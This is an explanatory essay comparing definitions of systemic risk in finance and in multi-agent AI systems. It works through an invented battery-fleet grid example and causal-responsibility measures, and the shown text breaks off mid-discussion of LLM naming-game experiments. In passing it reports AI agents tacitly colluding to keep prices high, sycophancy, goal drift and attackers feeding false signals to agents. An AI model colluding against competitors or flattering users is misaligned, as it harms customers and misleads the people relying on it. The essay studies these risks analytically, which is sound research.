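# Defining systemic risk in multi-agent systems: which events count and where the system ends

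## What is systemic risk, and what changes when the parts are agents?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, or a large part of it, fails, rather than a single component. The term comes from finance, where the textbook case is a banking system that stops lending because one bank's failure has brought down others. It also applies to an electricity grid or to a population in an epidemic. Economists and regulators have disagreed about its exact meaning since the 1980s. Researchers have now begun to use the term for groups of AI agents, which has extended the disagreement.

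### Risk, agents and system boundaries

A risk has three parts: an event that may happen, its probability, and its consequence. Analysts often multiply the probability by the consequence to get an expected loss. A transformer that fails once in fifty years and costs 5 million euros to replace has an expected loss of 100,000 euros a year, the same as a fuse panel that blows ten times a year at 10,000 euros a time. For systemic risk, this single figure leaves out too much, because it doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, minor ones. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic Risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank, keep severity and likelihood separate because people are tempted to discount a crisis as improbable, even though the damage would be very large.

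An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal. Trading programs, households and central banks are all agents. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. The effect can be direct, as when one bank lends to another, or indirect through a shared environment, as when two traders unaware of each other move the same price.

The system boundary determines which agents, assets and people count as part of the system. Where it is drawn affects whether an event looks local or widespread. De Bandt and Hartmann give the example of a country whose minor currency suddenly loses value because of the government's budget deficit. This is a local shock in the world's financial system, but it reaches almost everybody inside the country. Kane (1992), in *Government Officials as a Source of Systemic Risk in International Financial Markets*,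 complained that "systemic risk" referred to "unspecified dangers in the operation of an unspecified system", and he thought "system" was the trickier of the two words.

### From the failure of a firm to the failure of a market

Ozgöde's *The Emergence of Systemic Financial Risk* traces the term to William Cline, an economist in Washington who worked on the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. Around 1970 Cline had built statistical indicators to predict which individual countries would have trouble paying their debts. By 1982 he was studying the global financial system as a whole, asking whether it would survive if some of those countries stopped paying. In 1981 the nine largest American banks' loans to developing countries equaled 227.7 percent of the banks' capital, and 80 percent of that lending had gone to Brazil and Mexico. The banks had also borrowed heavily, so the failure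 of one or two could set off a cascade and cut the flow of credit to the rest of the economy. Cline used "systemic risk" in the title of his 1984 book on the crisis.

The best-known definition draws the same contrast between part and whole. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". They say the evidence for such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. This test is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show why the parts moved together. Ten banks that fail in the same week meet it whether the first failure caused the other nine or a collapse in house prices caused all ten.

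In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), Gerald Dwyer, an economist at the bank, compared Kaufman and Scott's definition with two others. In 2001 the Group of Ten, a forum of rich countries' finance ministries and central banks, had proposed defining systemic risk as the risk of an event that destroys value or confidence in a substantial portion of the financial system, badly enough that the wider economy probably suffers. Dwyer objected that this confuses the breakdown with one of its causes, the loss of confidence, and that it would cover an earthquake, a jump in the oil price or a coup, though he conceded that perhaps it should. Darryll Hendricks, a practitioner, had borrowed a definition from the natural sciences, in which the system moves from one equilibrium to a much worse one and feedback makes the move hard to reverse. Dwyer thought this approach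 was more likely to lead to a precise definition but found no economic content in it yet. He tentatively adopted Kaufman and Scott's definition, while noting that it leaves "breakdown" undefined.

Official bodies did not settle the definition either. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements described a disruption to financial services that comes from the impairment of "all or parts" of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, as quoted in *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System*. Including "or parts" removes the contrast between the whole system and its parts on which Kaufman and Scott had based their definition. John Taylor reviewed the debate in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* and found the term as "vague and amorphous" as it had been when Kaufman and Scott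 wrote. *Where is the ‘system’ in systemic risk literature?*, a later content analysis of 65 articles with "systemic risk" in their titles, reached much the same conclusion and found that most of the articles dealt with the components and contained little about the system.

Systemic risk is easy to confuse with systematic risk, which in asset pricing theory means the part of an investment's risk that comes from movements of the market as a whole. An investor who holds shares in hundreds of firms loses little from a fire at one of them, but a recession will still lower the value of nearly everything in the portfolio. A mild recession in which no bank fails is a systematic shock that causes no systemic failure. A systemic event can also start without a market-wide shock, for example when fraud ruins one regional bank and its creditors fail in turn.

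### Contagion, common shocks and the weight of the blow

De Bandt and Hartmann divide a systemic event into a shock and, usually, a mechanism that passes the shock on. Shocks range from idiosyncratic ones, which affect a single institution or the price of a single asset, to systematic ones, which affect the entire economy at once.

A systemic event in the narrow sense starts with bad news about one institution, its failure, or the crash of one market, and leads step by step to considerable harm at other institutions or markets. The broad sense also includes common shocks, which are severe and widespread and harm many institutions at the same time, even if none of them passes the harm on.

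Both kinds of event can be weak or strong. An event is weak if the other institutions suffer but survive, and strong if they fail or the other markets crash.

| | Weak: others lose but survive | Strong: others fail or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow sense: trouble spreads from one to the next | A bank fails; its creditors write off the loans and stay open | A bank fails; creditors that had been sound fail too (contagion) |
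| Added by the broad sense: one shock hits many at once | A recession cuts profits at most banks | A recession bankrupts a significant part of the banks |

The word "sound" in the table excludes a bank that was already failing when its neighbour failed. De Bandt and Hartmann speak of contagion only where the later victims were fundamentally solvent beforehand, or where the later markets would not have crashed without the first shock. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing what would have happened without that shock, which the data rarely show. The survey found that many tests for bank contagion did not control for all the macroeconomic conditions that might have caused the banks to fail together.

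De Bandt and Hartmann define systemic risk as the risk of strong events. Weak events don't count, however many there are, but one sound bank failing because of another is enough. They call it a systemic crisis only when a considerable number of banks fail and the system stops working properly. Kaufman and Scott's definition refers to an "entire system", so it would exclude the case where only a second bank fails. Two of the standard definitions in finance therefore already disagree about how large an event must be.

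The narrow and broad senses of systemic risk call for different remedies. If one failing bank threatens its neighbours, a central bank can stop the failure from spreading by giving that bank an emergency loan early. Such a loan does little when a recession is pushing all the banks towards failure, and the remedy then lies in general economic policy. Real crises tend to combine the two, since a downturn weakens many banks and makes a single failure more likely to spread. The two can also be hard to separate because of how some networks are structured. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe a hub with many spokes that deal with the hub but not with each other. Trouble at the hub spreads along these connections and is also a common shock to every spoke.

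### Risk that the participants create

In the scheme so far, something goes wrong and the system passes it on or fails to withstand it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes harm that participants produce by responding to events. It defines endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies, while exogenous risk comes from outside. Endogenous risk appears when individuals both react to their environment and change it through their actions.

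Danielsson and Shin illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000 and had to close. Each step pushes the deck slightly sideways, with a force of about 25 newtons, and a full left-right cycle takes one second. In a crowd walking at random, these pushes cancel out. If each person stepped independently, the chance of a thousand people falling into step would be a product of many small numbers, practically zero. But when a gust of wind moves the deck, everybody on it shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. The combined push moves the deck further, so they correct harder. Danielsson and Shin argue that, given enough people, the probability of walking in step is close to one. They cite tests by the bridge's engineers in which the movement grew only slightly as the number of pedestrians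 rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined.

The financial counterpart is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds followed portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as their price falls. The rule is harmless when one small fund follows it, because its sales do not move the market. But estimates at the time put the assets formally managed under the rule at about 100 billion dollars, some 3 percent of the market's value. The funds' sales lowered prices, which led the rule to require more sales. Prices fell by around 10 percent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. That drop required the funds to sell about 12 billion dollars of shares, but they had sold only 4 billion, and the rest was still to be sold when the market opened on Monday.

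Danielsson and Shin compare the two kinds of risk to roulette and poker. Gamblers' bets do not affect where the roulette ball lands, so past spins are a good guide to the odds. In poker, the outcome depends on what the other players do. Danielsson and Shin grant that in calm markets a trader loses little by treating the game as roulette. Their larger claim is that endogenous risk does the greatest damage, and they support it with three financial episodes chosen because they were dramatic. These episodes are enough to establish the mechanism, but they are weak evidence of its share of all crises. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) later modeled the feedback mathematically: traders act on the risk they perceive, their actions produce the actual risk, and the market is in equilibrium when the two agree.

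The Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, points out that agents' reactions cancel shocks most of the time, because the same news leads some to buy and others to sell. The danger comes when agents begin to act alike. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that if many institutions rely on the same AI model or the same data, they will respond to news more similarly than before.

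Passive parts can also cause each other to fail. When one power line trips, its load moves to the neighbouring lines and may overload them, even though power lines have no goals or perceptions. Agents also choose their responses, and can base them on what the others do or will probably do. The probability of a joint failure then no longer follows from each part's separate record, and the whole system may fail while every part works exactly as its designer intended. Behaviour that arises from interaction and can't be inferred from any single component is called emergent behaviour.

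### An invented example: ten batteries and one price

The following made-up case allows each definition to be applied to the same facts. A region has five districts that each use 200 megawatts (MW) of electricity, for a total of 1,000 MW. The grid operator has a reserve of 200 MW, spare generation that it can switch on at short notice, so supply can reach 1,200 MW. Ten AI agents, each working for a different owner, run one battery fleet each and aim to buy electricity when it is cheap. Each fleet adds 40 MW of demand when it charges.

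One afternoon the price drops and all ten charge. Demand rises by 400 MW to 1,400 MW, which is 200 MW more than the supply, so the operator cuts off one district to keep the other four running.

No single agent comes near to causing this. Forty megawatts is a fifth of the reserve, and even five fleets together only use it up. It takes six. Suppose that each fleet charges a fifth of the time and that the ten choose their moments independently. The probability that at least six are charging at a given moment is then

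$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{10-k}\approx 0.006,$$

or well under one percent. Now let all ten follow the same price signal, which is low a fifth of the time. Each fleet charges exactly as often as before, and the average extra demand is still 80 MW. But the probability of a shortage at a given moment is now 20 percent, and the shortage is always the full 200 MW. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time would find no difference between the two regions.

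De Bandt and Hartmann's categories fit this case only roughly. It resembles a common shock, because the price drop reaches all ten agents at once and no agent's trouble spreads to another. But the cheap electricity itself harms no one. The shortage comes from the agents' responses to it, as in endogenous risk. A definition of systemic risk for systems of agents has to take a position on four points, and each of them is open to question in the battery example.

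1. Interaction: must the harm come from agents reacting to one another? The ten all read the same price, and none of them needed to know that the other nine existed. Their only link was the reserve that they drew down together.
2. Sign: do only negative events count? The battery owners got the cheap electricity they wanted while one district lost its supply. Had only five fleets charged, their uncoordinated choices would have stored cheap power at no cost to anyone, and that too would have been a result of many agents acting in one system.
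3. Size: how much has to fail? One district in five went dark. For Kaufman and Scott the entire system would have to break down; for de Bandt and Hartmann a single further failure can be enough.
4. Boundary: which system is the measure? The cut-off district lost everything and the region lost a fifth. If the system consists of the ten agents and their batteries, nothing failed at all.

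## How has systemic risk been defined for interacting AI agents?

In December 2025, Fraunhofer FOKUS, an applied research institute in Berlin, published *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which gives an unusually explicit answer to these four questions. To identify risks that arise from the interaction of AI agents, the researchers first had to define what counts as one. Their study contains two definitions, and some events meet one but not the other.

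### Two definitions in one study

The scope statement limits a classification of systemic risks to negative events that are "detrimental or fatal", affect the entire system or its larger subsystems, and emerge from the interaction of more than one active agent. The agents can be simple programs, such as heating controllers, or learning systems whose next action nobody can predict. People and organisations also count as agents.

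A later chapter defines systemic risk again, as the risk of events connected with socio-technical systems, meaning people and technology organised to produce particular results. The events must significantly impair the system or a large part of it, or involve possible serious damage to "social values, assets or goods".

The "or" makes the later definition much wider. Serious damage is now enough by itself, however few people it affects and whether or not interaction caused it. Suppose one of the ten battery agents in the earlier example overcharges its cells and burns down a warehouse, while the grid and the other nine fleets keep running. The later definition covers this fire because it is serious damage to assets in connection with a socio-technical system. The scope statement excludes it, both because only one agent was involved and because no larger subsystem failed.

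Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude the fire, but it could also exclude some of the study's main cases. One is tacit collusion, in which competing sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement. One program raises its price slightly, a competitor's program detects the increase and raises its own, and the larger profit leads both to raise prices further. In an electricity market, customers then pay too much, but every trade goes through and the power supply continues. Whether the market is "impaired" depends on whether its function is to deliver electricity or to deliver it at a competitive price. The study's welfare scenario raises the same difficulty, since the administration keeps working while some applicants suffer.

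A better repair would keep the "or" and require interaction in both halves of the definition. It would then exclude the warehouse fire and still cover the collusion. But it would also cover a collision between two delivery robots that destroys one valuable cargo, so it would need a condition on extent too. Darius and colleagues include one in the study's introduction, where they speak of systemic risk when the consequences can affect "a large part of a society", but their later definition omits those words.

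The study describes its definitions as working definitions, "neither universal nor exhaustive", so it would be unfair to expect legal precision from them. But two people could apply them to the same incident, both quote them correctly, and reach opposite conclusions.

### Why only negative events?

Darius and colleagues argue that risks depend on events, and events depend on the domain (the field of activity in which they happen), so risks depend on the domain too. From this they infer that a classification "needs to consider only negative events".

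Domain dependence does not justify considering only negative events. Benefits also depend on the domain, so the same reasoning would equally justify considering only positive events. For example, storing cheap electricity at night for use in the evening is a benefit specific to power supply, just as a blackout is a harm specific to it.

They give a better reason a few lines earlier, that the word "risk" always connotes a negative effect. This point about usage is enough to justify a choice of subject, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a negative event, and their way of doing that is odd. They group intended, expected or required behaviour under "positive" and unintended, unexpected or unrequired behaviour under "negative", and they assess effects on the system by the system's goal. Under this grouping, software that fixes prices as the cartel that bought it intended would count as positive.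 Agents that happen upon a cheaper way to balance the grid would count as negative because their behaviour is unexpected, though few people would object to it.

Darius and colleagues list risks without tying them to a particular field, although the dependence of risks on the domain supports giving each field its own list. They assume that systems with similar structures produce similar emergent effects and therefore similar risks, and they accept that some risks on their list may never occur in a given field.

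### What falls outside the taxonomy

Their taxonomy covers only active, probabilistic agents that cause unintended behaviour. They treat unintended behaviour that stays inside the multi-agent system as a technical risk, an inefficiency or a failure. They call it systemic only if it affects other systems or the environment.

This gives a usable answer to the boundary question. In the battery example, the ten agents form the multi-agent system, and the region's electricity supply is part of its surroundings. The taxonomy covers this kind of harm because a district lost power even though the agents worked without a fault.

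The taxonomy's definition also excludes a lot. If ten warehouse robots block one another until none can move, their system has failed completely, which is the kind of breakdown Kaufman and Scott had in mind. But the taxonomy treats this as a technical failure unless the stoppage harms something outside the robots' own system. The definition is also limited to probabilistic agents, while the scope statement included deterministic ones. It would exclude a group of programs that all follow a fixed selling rule, as portfolio insurance did in 1987, unless a less predictable agent also took part.

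Deliberate harm is harder to classify because Darius and colleagues don't specify whose intentions "unintended" refers to. If a firm released a swarm of trading agents to crash a market and succeeded, the firm would have intended the result, but the exchange and the other traders would not. The study includes attackers who feed false signals to the agents in an electricity grid, which makes sense only if "unintended" refers to the intentions of whoever designed or runs the grid. The wording still excludes harm when the designer is the attacker.

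### Feedback as a warning sign

To find structures that might produce systemic risks, Darius and colleagues use a classification of emergent behaviour from Jochen Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005). Fromm sorts systems by feedback, especially by whether the behaviour of the whole influences the parts that produced it.

- **Type I** has no feedback from the whole to the parts. In a clock (Ia), every gear has a fixed role. In an avalanche or a row of falling dominoes (Ib), each part affects its neighbours.
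- **Type II** has such feedback. It is stable (IIa) when the feedback is damping, as when a high price reduces demand and the price comes down again. It is unstable (IIb) when the feedback is amplifying, as when people buy a share because others are buying it.
- **Type III** has several feedback loops. Amplifying and damping feedback together (IIIa) can produce bubbles of all sizes in a stock market. Type IIIb covers leaps in adaptation, often after a catastrophe has removed an obstacle.
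- **Type IV** covers the appearance of entirely new levels of organisation, such as life or culture.

Darius and colleagues set aside type I, which they associate with deterministic machines and passive components, and type IV, for which they know of no example in multi-agent systems. They consider type IIb the most likely to be involved in systemic risk and say it "usually leads to negative effects".

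Their example of herding in an electricity market shows why. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy, and the price rises a little. Trend-following programs then buy because the price is rising. The trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price moves away from the cost of generating electricity until an outside shock, or traders taking their profits, brings it down sharply.

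A minimal model makes the role of feedback clearer. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the price and its normal level in round $t$, and let the agents' reaction to that distance add $k\,d_t$ in the next round:

$$d_{t+1}=(1+k)\,d_t.$$

With $k=0.5$ the feedback is amplifying, and a deviation of 1 euro grows to about 58 euros in ten rounds. With $k=-0.5$ it is damping, and the same deviation shrinks to about a tenth of a cent in ten rounds. With $k=-2.5$ the agents overcorrect so much that the deviation changes sign each round and again reaches about 58 euros in size after ten. The price returns to normal only when $k$ lies between $-2$ and $0$.

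Damping feedback can therefore also be unstable. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) restates Fromm's type II to allow for this, saying that the feedback may be positive or negative and that the result may be stable or unstable in either case. Ten battery fleets could show such instability if the electricity price reacts to demand with a delay. All ten charge, the price jumps, all ten stop, the price falls and all ten start again. Each fleet acts against the price movement, yet the grid swings between overload and slack. Amplifying feedback can also be welcome. Fromm's examples include the growth of Silicon Valley, where good firms made the location more attractive to other good firms.

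Darius and colleagues also changed Fromm's scheme, apparently without noticing. In Fromm's version, damping feedback gives IIa, amplifying feedback gives IIb, and both together give IIIa. In theirs, IIa has both kinds of feedback, and IIb has only one, either damping or amplifying. Supply and demand, Fromm's example of a stable system, would then fall under IIb and count as unstable, because all its feedback is damping. In their grid scenario, however, they follow Fromm's version and classify as IIa the damping feedback from traders who sell in a boom and buy in a crash.

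Excluding type I causes a further problem because simple contagion belongs to that type. Fromm classes chain reactions and cascades that pass from neighbour to neighbour as type Ib, provided the whole does not act back on the parts. A chain of bank failures fits that description as long as no bank reacts to the state of the market. Darius and colleagues could reply that they never meant to exclude such a chain, since banks are not passive components, but their scheme then has no obvious place for it.

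The battery example is awkward too. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* expresses the difference between types I and II as a difference in what an agent's next move depends on:

$$\text{Type I: }\ \dot p_i=f_i(p_i,u_i,t)\qquad\qquad \text{Type II: }\ \dot p_i=f_i(P,u_i,t)$$

Here $\dot p_i$ is the rate at which agent $i$'s state changes, $p_i$ is its current state, $u_i$ is an input, $t$ is time and $P$ is the states of all the agents. The ten fleets are a type I system if the electricity price comes from a larger market they can't influence, because the price is then only an input. If their own demand moves the price, each fleet's behaviour depends on the others', and they are a type II system. The district could lose its supply in either case.

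By the end of the study, type IIb covers only some of the dangers. Herding and tacit collusion are type IIb, but Darius and colleagues assign the market with mixed trading strategies, the final blackout and the welfare scenario to type III. They had written earlier that telling risks from opportunities in type III requires looking at the entire socio-technical system. Fromm's types describe how an effect comes about, but they can't be used to determine whether it is harmful or how large it is.

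### Seventeen risks in seven groups

The final taxonomy draws on the feedback examples, a literature review and two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare administration.

| Group | What goes wrong | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little information, react badly to changes in one another's behaviour, or develop signals that make the system fragile | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication |
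| Start-up | Early decisions, possibly wrong ones, spread and persist | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit | Over time, behaviour settles on a harmful course | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding; strategic misalignment |
| Exit | Agents leave a system that they no longer trust | Emergent distrust |
| Coalition-building | Some agents group together against the others or control them | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion |
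| Resource management | Agents waste a shared resource or divide it unfairly | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Simple problems combine into larger ones | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour |

The groups cover mechanisms and stages in a system's life, and hardly any of the seventeen descriptions specifies how much harm must result. The evidence for inadequate communication, for example, comes from experiments with two agents in a small artificial world. In one experiment, the agents chased each other instead of dividing up the area where they had to collect items. In another, they blocked each other in a narrow passage. These are inefficiencies inside the agents' own system, which Darius and colleagues had earlier distinguished from systemic risk.

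The evidence on shared resources is stronger, because exhausting a resource that the whole group needs is much closer to a systemic failure than two agents obstructing each other. In a simulation called GovSim, language models had to manage a common resource without exhausting it. Of fifteen models, only the most advanced achieved even partial sustainability, and the best survival rate was below 54 percent.

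The complexification group doesn't fit the rule about negative events very well. Darius and colleagues call its members "meta-risks", which produce no negative outcome alone but combine simpler risks or transfer them to the system level. A lack of system-level safety, for example, is a condition in which harmful events may happen. The taxonomy works better as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a list of events that meet the study's definition. Darius and colleagues say that it is not comprehensive and that they found it hard to identify general patterns across the scenarios.

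### Failures between as few as two agents

Darius and colleagues consider their work closest to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate, and it doesn't require systemic harm.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict means that agents with different but partly compatible goals fail to cooperate. Collusion means that agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

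Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Emergent agency means a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Network effects include correlated failures among similar agents.

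One of their experiments shows how small a multi-agent failure can be. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models then had to clear a path together and failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each trained model had learned a workable convention, but the two conventions were incompatible. A blocked ambulance could lead to a death, but nobody would call that a collapse of the road system.

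Under the report's interaction condition, Hammond and colleagues exclude a risk if it "could arise in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. They also say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems. Both are limits on what they chose to study, and they don't claim that either follows from the nature of risk.

Their definition of conflict is precise enough to test. It covers any outcome, among agents with partly compatible goals, that lies off the Pareto frontier. An outcome $x$ is off the frontier if some other possible outcome $y$ would be at least as good for every agent and better for at least one:

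$$u_i(y)\ge u_i(x)\ \text{for all } i,\qquad u_j(y)>u_j(x)\ \text{for some } j,$$

where $u_i$ measures how good an outcome is for agent $i$. War usually qualifies, because a settlement on the same terms would have spared both sides the fighting. But two trading programs that miss a deal worth one euro to each are also in conflict, since the formula has no minimum size. And if one agent takes everything, the outcome may lie on the frontier, because any improvement for the others would cost that agent something.

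In the battery example, the result depends on who counts as an agent, and that choice sets the system boundary for this definition. All ten owners got the cheap electricity they wanted. If the formula includes only their interests, no alternative would have been better for any of them, and there was no conflict. But suppose the low price lasted two hours, so that five fleets could have charged in the first hour and five in the second without making anyone worse off. If the residents who lost power also count as agents, the outage is off the frontier, because that schedule would have kept their lights on.

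### A horizon without coordinates

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon as the boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of interacting language models becomes unstable even though each model remains aligned, meaning that it still behaves as its developers intended.

One definition of an emergent systemic risk is a collective property that meets three conditions. Tests of single models can't reveal it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it reduces system-level safety, reliability or accountability. The definition sets no minimum size for this reduction.

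The condition about single-model tests makes the classification depend on how good those tests are. If someone invents a test on one model that predicts the group's behaviour, the danger no longer counts as an emergent systemic risk, although it is just as great. Bisconti and colleagues also list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, among the risks in small groups of models. Sycophancy fails their condition because a conversation between one model and one person can already reveal it.

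Where the horizon lies depends on how the agents are connected, how opaque their reasoning is, and how far their goals drift apart. Bisconti and colleagues propose four indicators for these factors.

- *Contagion velocity* is the time that an error takes to reach half of the agents.
- *Misalignment diffusion* is the proportion of agents that adopt a risky behaviour.
- The *intent-opacity rate* is the fraction of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the records.
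- *Goal drift* is the divergence between the agents' original objectives and their behaviour after long interaction.

Researchers could measure some of these in a simulation today. For example, they could plant an error in one of 100 agents and have each agent with the error pass it to one new agent every round. The error would reach 64 agents after six rounds, so the contagion velocity would be six rounds. Despite the name, a lower figure means faster spread. Goal drift is harder to measure because researchers need a way to express objectives and behaviour on the same scale before they can calculate the distance between them.

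The horizon itself has no such measure. Measuring it would require a rule for combining connection, opacity and goal drift, and a value at which the group becomes unstable. Bisconti and colleagues supply neither. They describe the framework as conceptual and preliminary, with experiments to follow, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a follow-up, still calls the indicators preliminary. For now, the framework provides terms and a research programme, but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular system has crossed the horizon.

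The four indicators may also miss an important kind of failure. In the battery example, no error spread from one agent to another, so there was no contagion velocity to measure. Charging at a low price is not risky for a single fleet. The records showed the reason for every decision, and no agent's goal had changed. An observer watching the four indicators would have seen nothing unusual before the district lost its supply. Bisconti and colleagues mention similarity between models as a cause of false agreement and allow for further dimensions. Similarity of response would be a good one to add.

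They do offer one criterion that engineers could test. Beyond the horizon, corrective measures aimed at individual agents or connections no longer restore normal operation. In the battery example, the result of this test depends on how many agents a measure is allowed to target. Switching off one fleet would leave the region 160 MW short, while switching off five would end the shortage.

### Correlation, collapse and the four questions

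Two financial studies from autumn 2026 define systemic risk more briefly, and they differ on interaction and size. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an experimental study of language models trading in a simulated market, defines it as widespread instability that arises from correlated behaviour and impairs a system's normal functioning. Agents can behave alike without influencing one another, so correlation is a weaker requirement than interaction, and the ten batteries meet it easily. The experiments suggest that models' actions become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, choosing the best model for one firm may increase the risk to the market.

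*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) stays closer to the older banking definitions. It defines systemic risk as the risk that a common shock or a cascade of contagion brings down the whole system, so the failure of a single participant is not enough. The battery outage would not count under this definition, because four of the five districts kept their supply.

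In the table, "negative" means that a definition or its stated scope covers only harmful events.

| Definition | Interaction | Sign | Size | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darius and colleagues, scope statement | Required, between more than one active agent | Negative | The entire system or larger subsystems | One domain, or several that overlap |
| Darius and colleagues, later definition | Not mentioned | Negative | Significant impairment of the system or a large part of it, or possible serious damage of any extent | The socio-technical system, plus social values, assets and goods |
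| Hammond and colleagues, multi-agent risk | Required; excludes risks that arise in the same way with one AI system | Negative, by choice of subject | No minimum | Depends on whose interests count |
| Bisconti and colleagues, emergent systemic risk | Required, and invisible in tests of single models | Negative | Any loss of safety, reliability or accountability at system level | The network of interacting models |
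| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* | Correlated behaviour is enough | Negative | Widespread, and impairs normal functioning | The system in which the models operate, here a market |
| *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* | Contagion or a common shock | Negative | The system as a whole | The financial system |

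## When does a harm come from interaction rather than from one agent?

Several of these definitions count a harm only if interaction produced it, which is judged by comparing the group with a single agent. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that one AI system could create in essentially the same way, and Bisconti and colleagues exclude risks that tests of single models can reveal. Such a comparison can show that one agent was not enough to produce the harm, but not how many agents were needed or whether they affected one another at all.

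### Three tests on the battery outage

In the battery example, ten fleets charge at once and raise demand from 1,000 MW to 1,400 MW, but supply can reach only 1,200 MW.

The *alone* test runs one agent while the others stay idle. One fleet raises demand to 1,040 MW, and nothing fails.

The *removal* test switches off one agent and leaves the others as they were. Supply is still 160 MW short, so the operator has to cut off a district anyway. The result is the same whichever fleet is removed, so no single fleet is a necessary cause. If a court asked each owner whether the district would have kept its power without that owner's fleet, all ten could truthfully answer no, and by this test none of them caused the outage.

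The *smallest failing set* is the smallest group of agents whose actions produce the harm while everyone else stays idle. It takes six fleets to exceed the reserve, so any six of the ten qualify. This gives 210 possible sets, and each fleet belongs to 126 of them.

The removal test fails because the outage is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than were needed to produce it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result by voting differently, yet the votes elected him. The same problem arises in law, where Richard Wright's NESS test, with which Halpern compares his own definition, counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Every battery fleet passes that test, because it is a necessary member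 of some group of six that is sufficient to cause the outage.

Overdetermined harm doesn't always come from interaction. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. The removal test gives the same result here as for the ten fleets, because removing any one cause would not have prevented the harm. The two cases differ under the alone test, because the match would have burned down the forest by itself, while a single fleet would have done no harm.

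| | Without one of the causes, no harm | Without one of the causes, the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| One cause alone is enough | One fleet overcharges its cells and burns down a warehouse | Match and lightning in a dry forest |
| One cause alone is not enough | Exactly six fleets charge; match and lightning in a forest so wet that it takes both | All ten fleets charge |

Interaction is a possible explanation only in the bottom row, where the smallest failing set has at least two members.

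Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this reasoning into a number. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes it takes before the outcome depends on that agent. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the outage, four other fleets would have to be idle before the district's supply depended on any one of the remaining six, so each fleet's degree is 1/5. Had only six fleets charged, each would have had a degree of 1.

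Responsibility in this sense assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect given what it knows. If a battery owner believes that the other nine fleets charge independently, each a fifth of the time, the owner's degree of blame for charging is about 0.018. If the owner instead knows that all ten fleets follow the same price, the degree of blame for the same act is 0.2, eleven times as much.

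The results also depend on how one describes the harm. Switching off one fleet reduces the shortage from 200 to 160 MW, so every fleet is a necessary cause of "a shortage of 200 MW", but none is a necessary cause of "a district without power". Halpern regards this kind of dependence as an advantage because the argument then becomes about which model describes the world better. To define systemic risk, people therefore have to agree on the event before they look for its causes.

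### Influence between agents, direct and through a shared fund

Even a large failing set doesn't show how the agents' actions combined. Agents can influence one another directly, by exchanging messages or trading, or indirectly, through a resource or price that they all use. They can also fail alike without influencing one another, because they share a model or react to the same signal.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) isolates direct influence in a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. All agents in a group ran on the same language model, and the researchers varied the group size.

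*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, showed that a group of agents can develop a bias that none of its members has. In newer experiments, a single agent running on Alibaba's Qwen chose evenly between the two words in every pair, but groups of 24 such agents favoured one of the words, slightly for some pairs and strongly for others. For one pair, single agents running on Meta's Llama preferred one word, while groups of six or more settled on the other. The bias grew with the size of the group, until above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

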